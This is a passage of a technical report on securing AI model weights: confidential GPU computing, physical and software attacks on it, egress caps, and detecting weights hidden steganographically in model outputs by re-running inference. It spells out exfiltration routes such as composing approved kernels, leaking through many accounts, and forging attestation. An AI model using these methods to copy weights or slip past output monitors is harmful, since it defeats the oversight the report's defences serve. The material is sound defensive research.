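At six minutes per weight, a trillion weights would take a single GPU about 11 million years. Even divided among ten million GPUs, the work would take more than a year and use far more computing power than training a rival model would. Horvath and colleagues expect their attack to extend to datacentre GPUs at a higher cost, possibly with several probes per chip. A busy server would also be harder to attack because it processes many users' requests together and the attacker would know few of the inputs.

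Bulk copying is far more realistic, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the model's size. Splitting a model across many chips gives some protection against an attacker with a recorder on one server, but much less against someone who controls the system that installs drivers across a fleet, who could copy every slice at once. Controlling who can change drivers and log in as an administrator is therefore more urgent for a datacentre operator than shielding chips against electromagnetic probes.

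Small models on customers' devices are much more exposed. The three-billion-parameter phone model mentioned earlier is far smaller than the 11 GB of weights that Jain and colleagues rebuilt. A device's owner can open it, restart it and record its traffic for as long as they like. They can also choose the inputs, which makes attacks like BarraCUDA easier, though recovering billions of weights individually would still be impractical.

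## How can weights be protected while a chip is using them?

The bulk-copying attacks in the previous section needed either control of a server's software or a recorder on its connections. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that aims to stop both. It isolates a running program and its data from whoever operates the machine, and lets a developer check what the machine is running before sending it a key. On Nvidia's newest accelerators, it encrypts the weights on the way to the chip and between chips, but the weights are still unencrypted in HBM.

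### From a signed report to a decrypted model

Cloud companies usually divide their servers into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and can normally read their memory. Some recent processors can create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. Nvidia added a matching mode to its datacentre GPUs in the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200). The GPU mode works only alongside a processor that can create confidential virtual machines.

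Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe how such a machine starts. With a developer's key service added, the process has seven steps:

1. The GPU checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. It then blocks outside access to most of its control settings and to a protected region of its memory.
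2. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and measures its software, which means computing a digest of it.
3. The GPU's driver, which runs in the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU produces a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares these with Nvidia's reference values and traces the signature back to a secret that Nvidia built into the chip.
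5. The virtual machine sends the GPU's report and the processor's own signed report to the key service, which compares them with the versions the developer has approved.
6. If they match, the key service unwraps the data key and sends it in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with one of the keys from step 3 and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them inside its protected region.

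The key service also sends a new random number each time, which the signed reports must include, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

If an operator adds a memory-copying program to the virtual machine, the machine's digest changes and the operator doesn't get the key. But the developer has to approve a new digest for every software update. Anyone who can edit the list of approved digests can in effect unlock the model, so changes to that list should require the same two-person rule as changes to the key policy.

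A signed report proves which software started, but that software may still have flaws. If the approved serving program has a bug that lets users read its memory, the key service will release the key anyway.

### Who can still reach the weights

With confidential computing, a developer no longer has to trust the cloud company, at least as far as software is concerned, but still has to trust several other parties.

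| Party | Access to the weights |
|---|---|
| Cloud company's administrators and hypervisor | None through software, if the protections work |
| Other customers on the same hardware | None, on the same condition |
| The server's remote-management chip | None; it sees only basic information about the GPU's health |
| Programs inside the confidential virtual machine | Full |
| Staff who set the key service's policy | They decide which software gets the key |
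| Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | They could sign firmware that leaks the weights |
| Someone who can open the chip and probe it | Possible; Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent this |

Developers also have to take much of Nvidia's system on trust, because most of the firmware and some of the software are closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to read each of about 4.2 million positions in an H100 GPU's control area, as a hostile operator might. They got a value from 7.94% of the positions in normal mode, but only 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable positions, and Nvidia hasn't published what all of them do.

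They also found gaps in the encryption of traffic between the processor and the GPU. The contents of control commands were encrypted, but information about their order and status was not. A hostile operator could therefore watch the GPU's activity and perhaps skip, repeat or reorder commands. These leaks count as traces under the earlier classification, and none exposed weights.

The weights travel through Nvidia's closed CUDA software, which Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect, so they could only infer that it encrypts large transfers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some direct evidence. When 8.25 gibibytes moved from a GPU to the processor, the decryption software handled 8.44 gibibytes, enough to account for the whole transfer. The test shows that bulk encryption is working on this connection, although weights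 travel in the opposite direction when a model loads.

### What the chips encrypt

The table shows where a model's weights are encrypted when a developer runs it on several GPUs in confidential mode.

| Location | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs in one server | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
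| HBM | Not encrypted; the GPU restricts access | Not encrypted; the GPU restricts access |
| Network between servers | Outside the protection | Outside the protection |

Jain and colleagues, who developed the CloakLM defence, describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt it.

HBM is the most important entry in the table. Weights there appear to be unencrypted even in confidential mode, though sources conflict. Jain and colleagues say that HBM holds unencrypted weights behind access rules, because encrypting every read would slow the model down too much. Gu and colleagues agree that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the chip works on it. Nvidia's own white paper mentions keys for "GPU memories" in passing, but it describes the GPU decrypting data once it reaches the protected region, and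 it never describes HBM encryption. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but this appears to be a mistake.

An attacker who gets past the access rules, for example through a firmware flaw, would find usable weights. Physically reading the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much harder because, as Gu and colleagues note, the attacker would have to open the tightly layered package that holds the GPU and its memory, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

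The boundary also limits how large a protected model can be. On Blackwell, one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. If a developer splits a model over several servers, it has to encrypt the traffic between them separately, and any server without confidential computing exposes its share of the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack at close to normal speed, but no published measurements support this claim.

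Encryption slows loading. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second from processor to GPU in confidential mode, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without it. If a 1 TB model is split across eight GPUs, each GPU's 125 GB share would take 13 to 36 seconds to load instead of about 2.5. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data moving between servers must pass through both servers' processors. This probably matters most in reinforcement learning, where the trainers keep sending out new weights.

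Part of the delay comes from a staging area in ordinary memory, where the processor puts encrypted data for the GPU to read. A newer standard, TDISP, removes this step by letting the GPU connect directly to the confidential virtual machine. Blackwell supports TDISP, but the processor, firmware and drivers must support it too, and Asad and Grunseid didn't yet have a system with support in every component.

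### What confidential mode costs in speed

Once the weights are in HBM, the slowdown from protecting them depends heavily on the serving software. Jain and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the added delay at roughly 10% to 20%, and tests in 2026 found delays ranging from almost nothing to 39%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential inference increased the wait for the first token by 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% for the 30-billion-parameter one, and reduced total token output by 15% and 17%. Wang and colleagues report the output reductions as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. They suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra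 capacity, but didn't investigate the cause of the slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows down B200 GPUs. A processor runs a model by sending the GPU many small commands, and confidential mode makes each one take about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with vLLM, each step of generating text needed about 185 commands. The delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, which cut output by a third. An operator can avoid most of this loss by recording a sequence of commands once and then sending it as a single command.

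Some serving software loses more time because it waits for each new token to return over the encrypted connection before starting the next step. Moving that transfer to a background process almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU.

| Test on B200 GPUs | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| 72-billion-parameter model, one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
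| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Same model, eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Same model, eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

The remaining slowdown with several GPUs comes from encrypting NVLink traffic, which software can't avoid. It is greatest for short answers because the GPUs exchange the most data while reading the user's question. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, so training took 11% to 13% longer at 16-bit precision and 24% longer in one test at 8-bit precision.

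Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from reporting small slowdowns. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdowns on Blackwell, but it sells the chips. These results can still be consistent with the larger slowdowns reported by Mozilla's researchers, who tested an older GPU and don't describe comparable tuning.

The slowdown also increases the number of copies. If confidential mode reduced output by 15%, a developer with 500 busy replicas would need about 88 more to serve the same users. With a 3% reduction, it would need about 15 more. The extra replicas would also be protected, so the increase is a weak argument against confidential computing.

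### Attacks on the processor's protection

The GPU's protection depends on the processor's, because the confidential virtual machine controls the GPU and handles the weights before they reach it. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite eight studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and four of flaws in TDX, all since 2022. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, if operators install them.

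Physical attacks are harder to fix. In autumn 2025, two research teams demonstrated attacks that use a small device inserted between a server's processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven, used about $50 of parts on machines with older DDR4 memory. It read memory protected by Intel's SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 on newer DDR5 machines. It recovered the keys that fully updated Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

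A stolen signing key is especially dangerous for model weights because an attacker could use it to sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and the key service would then send the model's key to that machine. TEE.fail also showed that its attack undermined attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, even though it didn't attack the GPU itself.

Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's position is less clear, because its white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists protection against devices attached to PCIe and DDR memory among its goals. The GPU can encrypt its own PCIe traffic, but it has to rely on Intel or AMD to protect the DDR memory.

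Each chip has its own identity, so a developer can reduce the danger by having its key service accept reports only from a list of known processors and GPUs. A signing key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list would then be useless. An attacker with physical access to a listed machine could still succeed, so the building still needs guards and locks. On rented servers, the cloud company provides them, so a developer that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting the company still has to trust it with the hardware.

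### CloakLM: scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM tries to make a stolen copy of the memory harder to use. It is a software defence with about 300 lines of code, which Jain and colleagues added to vLLM and PyTorch. It needs no special hardware and works in three ways:

- **Traffic shaping** fills the spare capacity of the PCIe connection with harmless reads and writes. These slow down anyone copying the GPU's memory over the same connection and add noise to a recording.
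- **Weight shuffling** loads the layers in a random order, so their order on the connection and their addresses no longer match the order in the model.
- **Page remapping** scatters each matrix over 2 MB pages in random places in HBM. The GPU's address system keeps track of them, so the model runs as before.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Traffic shaping increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Page remapping reduced the share of address ranges stored side by side from over 90% to under 3%. When they repeated the eight-hour reconstruction test from the previous section, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB with CloakLM, compared with 11 GB without it.

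In a simulated PCIe attack on a small two-category classifier, weight shuffling cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The delays were small. Traffic shaping added 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 36 seconds to loading the largest. Remapping took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Operators can repeat it while the model runs, and doing so every 1,500 steps had no noticeable effect on speed.

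These results depend on the attacker not knowing where the pages are. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the page tables, but a full copy of a GPU's memory includes those tables, so the results are little evidence of how well CloakLM would protect weights from a state.

Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that CloakLM doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and that it doesn't cover training, timing signals or data left in memory after use. They aim to make theft more expensive than training an equivalent model, but an eight-hour test can't show whether they have achieved this.

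CloakLM therefore requires trusting the hypervisor, which confidential computing is meant to make unnecessary. A developer who distrusts the cloud company's software needs confidential computing. CloakLM could add some protection for the unencrypted weights in HBM, or for weights on accelerators that have no confidential mode.

### What SL5 would require of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the server. Under their draft SL5 standard, data arrives at the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt it. The accelerator encrypts data again before sending it to memory that the server can read. On today's Nvidia systems, by contrast, the weights are briefly unencrypted inside the processor's confidential virtual machine.

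The table compares the draft's main hardware requirements with Blackwell.

| SL5 requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity, secure key storage and signed reports | Largely present |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls without the server's help | Depends on the processor's protection |
| Encrypted connections between accelerators | Present for up to eight GPUs |
| Physical tamper protection for compute cores and memory | No protection claimed against sophisticated physical attacks |
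| Only authorised code runs on the accelerator | Nvidia signs the firmware; checks on other code depend on the processor |

If accelerators met the second requirement, an attack like TEE.fail would matter much less, because the processor would never hold the unencrypted weights or the key to them.

Approving each program separately isn't enough, because an attacker can steal weights by combining programs that are harmless on their own. Suppose one approved program copies a matrix into a buffer and another sends a buffer's contents to the user. Running the first on a matrix of weights and then running the second sends those weights to the user. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

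Some researchers see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the developer doesn't have to trust the host processor. The accelerator's firmware attests both the individual tasks and their order, so if someone rearranged approved tasks to leak weights, the sequence would no longer match.

A developer can also work on the problem without a chip maker's help by combining many small operations into a few large programs, known as fused kernels. It would then have to verify that none of these programs can leak weights, alone or in combination. With fewer programs, there are fewer combinations to check, but engineers would have to write and verify new programs whenever the model's design changed.

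Stronger memory isolation and tamper protection have to come from the chip manufacturers. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press for them while the manufacturers are still designing the hardware. That leaves little time to meet the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

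## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights in?

If the protections on a chip fail, an intruder who has the unencrypted weights still has to move them out of the data centre. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system, make this step slow. They suit AI models because the weights are huge and models mostly need to send out text. A page of 500 English words takes up about 3 KB, so a 2 TB model is the size of about 670 million pages.

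### How long a transfer takes

The time a thief needs depends on two numbers:

time = size / rate

Engineers usually measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte has eight bits, so a 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits. Sending it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). Quantizing the weights to 4 bits reduces the 185 days to about 46. The table adds some smaller items from earlier sections.

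| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 4-bit version | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Distilled 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days |
| Adapter | 8 GB | 64 seconds | 18 hours |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | Under a millisecond |

A limit that holds back the full model for months barely delays an adapter and gives no protection to a key.

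Slowing a theft also helps only if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a thief has a 16% chance of finishing a 185-day transfer unnoticed and a 63% chance of finishing a 46-day one. If p is 0.1%, the value they assume, those chances rise to 83% and 95%.

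### Many sites and many accounts

A cap on each connection does little if a thief can use many connections at once. Suppose a developer keeps a copy of the model at each of 20 sites and caps each site's outgoing data at 1 Mbit/s. A thief who controls all 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the weights from each, and would have the 16-bit model in about nine days or a 4-bit version in just over two.

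*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At 1 Mbit/s per server, a 2 TB model would leak in full in 27 minutes, before anyone could respond. A developer therefore needs a single limit for the whole model, divided among all the sites that hold it. Each new site reduces the share of the limit available to the others.

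An intruder on a public service's servers could also hide data in the answers sent to customer accounts that the intruder controls. Brown and colleagues estimated how much could leave this way. They assumed that the service has 100 million daily users, that the intruder controls at most 0.2% of them, and that hidden data makes up at most a tenth of what those accounts receive. The table applies their upper estimates to the trillion-parameter model.

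| What each user receives per day | 16-bit weights | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| The same, plus one image | 65 days | 16 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 3.3 days | 20 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 2.1 hours | 31 minutes |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an attacker with half as many accounts would need twice as long. The type of output matters a lot, since a single image contains about 50 times as much data as the day's text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and audio. The language model's servers then need only enough bandwidth for text.

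### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard puts its strictest limits around small parts of the developer's network, which Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves. These hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including the systems for training, running and studying them. The enclaves sit inside a larger SL5 network, where staff work and less capable models run. This larger network has no connection to outside networks.

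Four rules apply to each enclave:

- It occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Only code that the organisation has tested and signed can run inside.
- Transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives, under guard or similar safeguards.

The cap is built into hardware so that it still works if an intruder takes over the enclave's software undetected. Thiergart and colleagues say each organisation should set its own cap based on the model's size and the attackers it expects. They also call for monitoring traffic patterns and searching for hidden data, but treat the cap as the protection that remains if those measures fail.

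This design assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that must leave. If they aren't, the draft says the organisation needs other controls. The assumption is safe when the output is text for people to read. If 1,000 researchers each read ten pages of output a day, together they need an average of 2.8 kilobits per second. Even with a cap ten times higher, sending out a 2 TB model would take 18 years.

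Limiting outgoing data is less safe for the draft's main use case, a company close to automating its own AI research. Suppose 100,000 AI agents each send 50 tokens per second out of the enclave. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so the agents need 85 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 2 TB model in just over two days. To reduce the traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave could remove a model's reasoning before sending its answer, which would cut 95% of the data if the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer. They also suggest sending out only summaries or high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out.

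Training across several sites is harder to fit into this design. Cursor's trainers sent a few gigabytes of weight changes at every step, and sending 4 GB at 1 Mbit/s takes about nine hours. A courier who carries a 14 TB checkpoint on drives for five hours moves data much faster, at an average of 6 Gbit/s, not counting the time to copy it on and off. But the sites would still wait hours for each exchange, and every drive would be another copy to track.

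Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules or require very different methods. They speculate that sites could, for example, use reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. They also leave open whether a long-distance network connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, the need to use physical media will still severely constrain such training.

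### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic has limited outgoing data without isolating its systems from the internet. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025), the company restricts the rate of outbound traffic, which makes the weights harder to steal because they are so large. Its security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that weights are leaving.

Anthropic expected to reach limits on outgoing data so low that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It presented this as a future goal, so its limits in May 2025 were probably not that low. The controls are part of its ASL-3 protections, which have a more modest aim than SL5.

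Anthropic also reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems. In its 2026 roadmap, the company promised to maintain its protections, which presumably include these limits.

### Allowing for smaller copies

Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to retrain a model afterwards could compress its weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability. The evidence is weaker near the top of that range because it comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not from testing what the restored model could do.

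RAND had already advised developers in 2024 to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less. On that assumption, a cap of 1 Mbit/s protects a 2 TB model for 18.5 days instead of 185. To get back to 185 days, the developer has to lower the cap to 0.1 Mbit/s.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further so that its weights followed fewer patterns. This raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
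- **Changing the weights over time.** A server can regularly rearrange a model's weights without affecting its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of this protection. They recovered a useful version of one layer cheaply, although recovering a whole model was much harder.
- **Marking the weights.** They hid a 128-bit label in one layer, recording when and where that copy was running. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training.

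Brown and colleagues prefer the third defence because it is cheap and effective. Like the watermarks described earlier for customers' copies, it helps investigators after a theft but doesn't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief who knew about the label could remove it.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An egress limit can't distinguish an ordinary answer from one of the same length that has part of the weights hidden in it. Hiding data in ordinary-looking content is called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect it by rerunning the model on a sample of its answers.

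A model normally picks each token partly at random, and those choices could hide messages. But the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so another machine running the same model with the same question and seed should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Small differences remain because chips round their results, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busier. In the experiments, these differences left the choice of token uncertain at only about 2% of positions.

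The check has four steps:

1. The server that connects users to the model logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample from the log and runs the model on it.
3. For each token in an answer, the verification server estimates how likely an honest server was to pick it with that seed.
4. It flags unlikely tokens, and security staff investigate if too many come from the same user or machine.

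The number of tokens that pass the check at each position determines how much data an answer can hide. If A tokens pass at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits. Without a check, an intruder could choose any of 100,000 tokens, which gives nearly 17 bits per position, or about 8,300 bits in a 500-token answer. If the check allows only one token at 98% of positions and two at the rest, an answer of that length can carry about 10 bits.

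Real checks are less precise than this example. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. On the largest, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, which makes a theft take more than 200 times as long. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. A 4-bit version half that size would take more than 100 days.

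The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate for the largest model, giving it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. In a sample of a million honest tokens, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100. Staff can't investigate every flagged token at either rate, so they have to look for patterns across users, machines or periods of time.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the verification server already has the full answer and can process all the tokens in parallel instead of one by one. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, regardless of how many answers the service sends.

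The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The weights can't leave by any other route, such as a stolen drive or signals in the timing of answers.
- The verification server is honest, and the intruder can't alter the logs.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the randomness, because the choice of seed could itself carry a message.

These assumptions are hard to meet when an intruder already controls the servers that run the model. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives attackers another target. But it only needs to send out its verdicts, so its egress limit can be far stricter than the public service's.

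Some weaknesses remain even if the assumptions hold. Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens uncertain. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose tokens. Some versions of it could leave more room for hidden data. The method also only detects hidden data, so to stop the data from leaving, the developer would have to hold back answers until they passed the check, or restrict suspicious users and machines.

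### Who is right about rate limits?

RAND reported a "heated debate" among the experts it consulted in 2024 about limiting the output of systems with access to weights. Some considered limits extremely useful for prevention and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for research systems and the second for large public services.

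For research at SL3, RAND suggests letting authorised staff run their own code on the weights while limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 2 TB model, that is less than 20 GB a year, so copying out even a 4-bit version would take more than 25 years. A server limited to 400 kilobytes per hour, another of RAND's examples, could send out at most about 3.5 GB a year.

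RAND's third example is much looser, with a suggested monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. That allows 600 GB a year in total, so an intruder who controlled every account could remove a 4-bit version in ten months. Staying within 20 GB a year would limit each researcher to about 33 MB a month. That is enough for 11,000 pages of text, but a single large weight matrix of 134 MB would use up four months' quota. Researchers could therefore read plenty of results but would have to analyse large files on the protected server.

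A public service has to send out far more. At ten pages a day each, the 100 million users in Brown and colleagues' estimate would receive 3 TB a day, which is more than the size of the model. Any cap that allows this traffic would also let a thief send out the 16-bit weights in 16 hours, or a 4-bit version in four. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to compress the answers so that the cap can be lower. Sending token numbers instead of letters would cut an average word from 48 bits to about 23, but this would only double the time the thief needs.

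An intruder who used all of that capacity would leave customers without answers, so the developer would probably notice within minutes. A hidden theft would take longer, and checking the answers could slow it further. If the result for the 30-billion-parameter model also held for much larger ones, stealing the 16-bit weights through 3 TB of daily text would take at least 133 days, and stealing a 4-bit version would take at least 33. A developer with a large public service therefore needs output checks and close monitoring as well as a cap. For a research system, a strict cap can protect the weights for years if the intruder has no other way to get them out.

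## When is a copy gone, and when should one be kept?

Once a copy of the weights is gone, a developer no longer has to encrypt it, guard it or limit the data leaving its server. But a delete command usually removes only a reference to the weights and leaves the weights themselves in storage. Some copies also have to be kept, because investigators, courts, researchers or the developer may need the model later.

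### What a delete command leaves behind

When someone deletes a file from an ordinary disk, the operating system removes the file's entry from its index and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until another file overwrites them, which can take months if the disk has plenty of room.

Networked storage is often designed to keep deleted files. In an object store with versioning, a delete command may only hide the file, and its earlier versions remain until someone removes each one or an expiry rule does. Many stores also copy files to a second region. Administrators can choose not to pass deletions on to that region, so that one mistake doesn't destroy both copies. A snapshot preserves every file that was on a disk when the snapshot was taken. If a developer keeps each daily backup for 90 days, a model it deletes today will remain in the backups for up to 90 days.

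Flash drives, which most servers use, can keep old data after a program overwrites a file. Their memory cells wear out, so the drive spreads its writing evenly across them. It puts the new data in fresh cells and leaves the old data where it was until it needs the space. Users also can't reach some cells, which the drive keeps as spare capacity. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can address only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold a complete 200-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

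### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote these guidelines for NIST, which published them as Special Publication 800-88. A public draft of the second revision appeared in July 2025 and the final version in September. The draft defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and describes three methods:

- Clear protects against someone who tries to recover the data through the device's normal interface.
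- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but the device may still be usable.
- Destroy gives the same protection as purge and leaves the device unable to store data.

The table applies these methods to equipment leaving service. The accelerator column is an interpretation of the general definitions.

| Method | Hard disk | Flash drive | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
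| Clear | Overwrite every address | Overwrite or reset, which may miss spare cells | Overwrite the HBM |
| Purge | The drive's own sanitize command | The drive's own sanitize command | Cut the power until the HBM loses its contents, then erase any permanent memory |
| Destroy | Melt or incinerate | Melt or incinerate | Melt or incinerate |

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that states have the laboratory techniques that purging is meant to defeat. A developer worried about states should therefore purge or destroy any drive that has held unencrypted weights.

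Several familiar ways of destroying data work less well than people expect. Some organisations used to overwrite hard disks up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard say this adds very little protection. Degaussing, which erases a disk with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash and may be too weak for newer disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against relying on shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small area.

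A broken drive may not respond to an erase command. The manufacturer may replace it if the customer sends it back, but the drive then leaves the customer's control with the data still on it. If the drive held weights, destroying it and buying a new one costs little.

An accelerator's HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The board may also have a little permanent memory for firmware and settings, which is usually far too small for a model but could hold a key. Buyers can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the memory in a product and whether it keeps data without power. In most servers, the local drive is a much bigger concern than the accelerator.

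The draft SL5 standard has no rules on sanitizing drives. It covers ten control families from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, but not media protection. Thiergart and colleagues limited this first draft to measures that take years to prepare, and expect organisations to apply most controls from existing high-security baselines as well. Those baselines matter because organisations have to sanitize the encrypted drives that carry large transfers between weight enclaves.

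### Erasing 2 TB by destroying 32 bytes

Overwriting a 20 TB disk at an assumed 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours. Cryptographic erasure takes a fraction of a second because it destroys only the key. If a developer encrypts a 2 TB model with a 32-byte key and later destroys every copy of the key, the encrypted file is as useless as random data.

Cryptographic erasure also works on storage that the developer can't physically reach. A cloud customer doesn't know which drives hold its files and can't send them erase commands, so Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure may be its only option. It covers old versions, snapshots and backups too, as long as they contain only encrypted data. It is also the only form of deletion that works on an encrypted copy a thief has already taken, provided the thief never got the key.

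With envelope encryption, the developer should destroy the master key rather than the data key, because backups of the weights are likely to include wrapped copies of the data key, which can't be decrypted without the master key. But if the same master key protects 100 checkpoints, destroying it makes all 100 unreadable. A developer that wants to delete models separately needs a separate master key for each model.

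Cryptographic erasure fails if any of these conditions isn't met:

- The weights were encrypted before they first reached the storage. If someone turned on encryption later, the drive may still hold unencrypted data in old cells.
- No copy of the key survives in a backup, in another company's custody or in a server's memory.
- No decrypted copy of the weights survives anywhere.
- The encryption remains unbroken for as long as the weights are sensitive.

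The second condition conflicts with the precautions developers take against losing keys. If any three of five people can rebuild a key from their shares, at least three must destroy their shares to erase the model, and nobody can be sure that those people didn't keep duplicates. Many cloud key services also wait days or weeks before destroying a key, in case the customer requested it by mistake. According to NIST, the final version of the guidelines adds advice on destroying keys and clarifies when an organisation can rely on keys it manages outside the storage device.

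### Retiring a hypothetical model

Suppose a developer retires M1, the imaginary model from the earlier inventory, and wants to keep no copies. One master key protects the object store and the registries, but the 500 servers saved decrypted weights on their disks. All quantities are assumptions.

| Location | Copies | Does destroying the master key work? | What else the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
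| Object store, with two old versions | 3 | Yes | Nothing |
| Five registries | 5 | Yes | Nothing |
| Backup under a separate key | 1 | No | Destroy that key |
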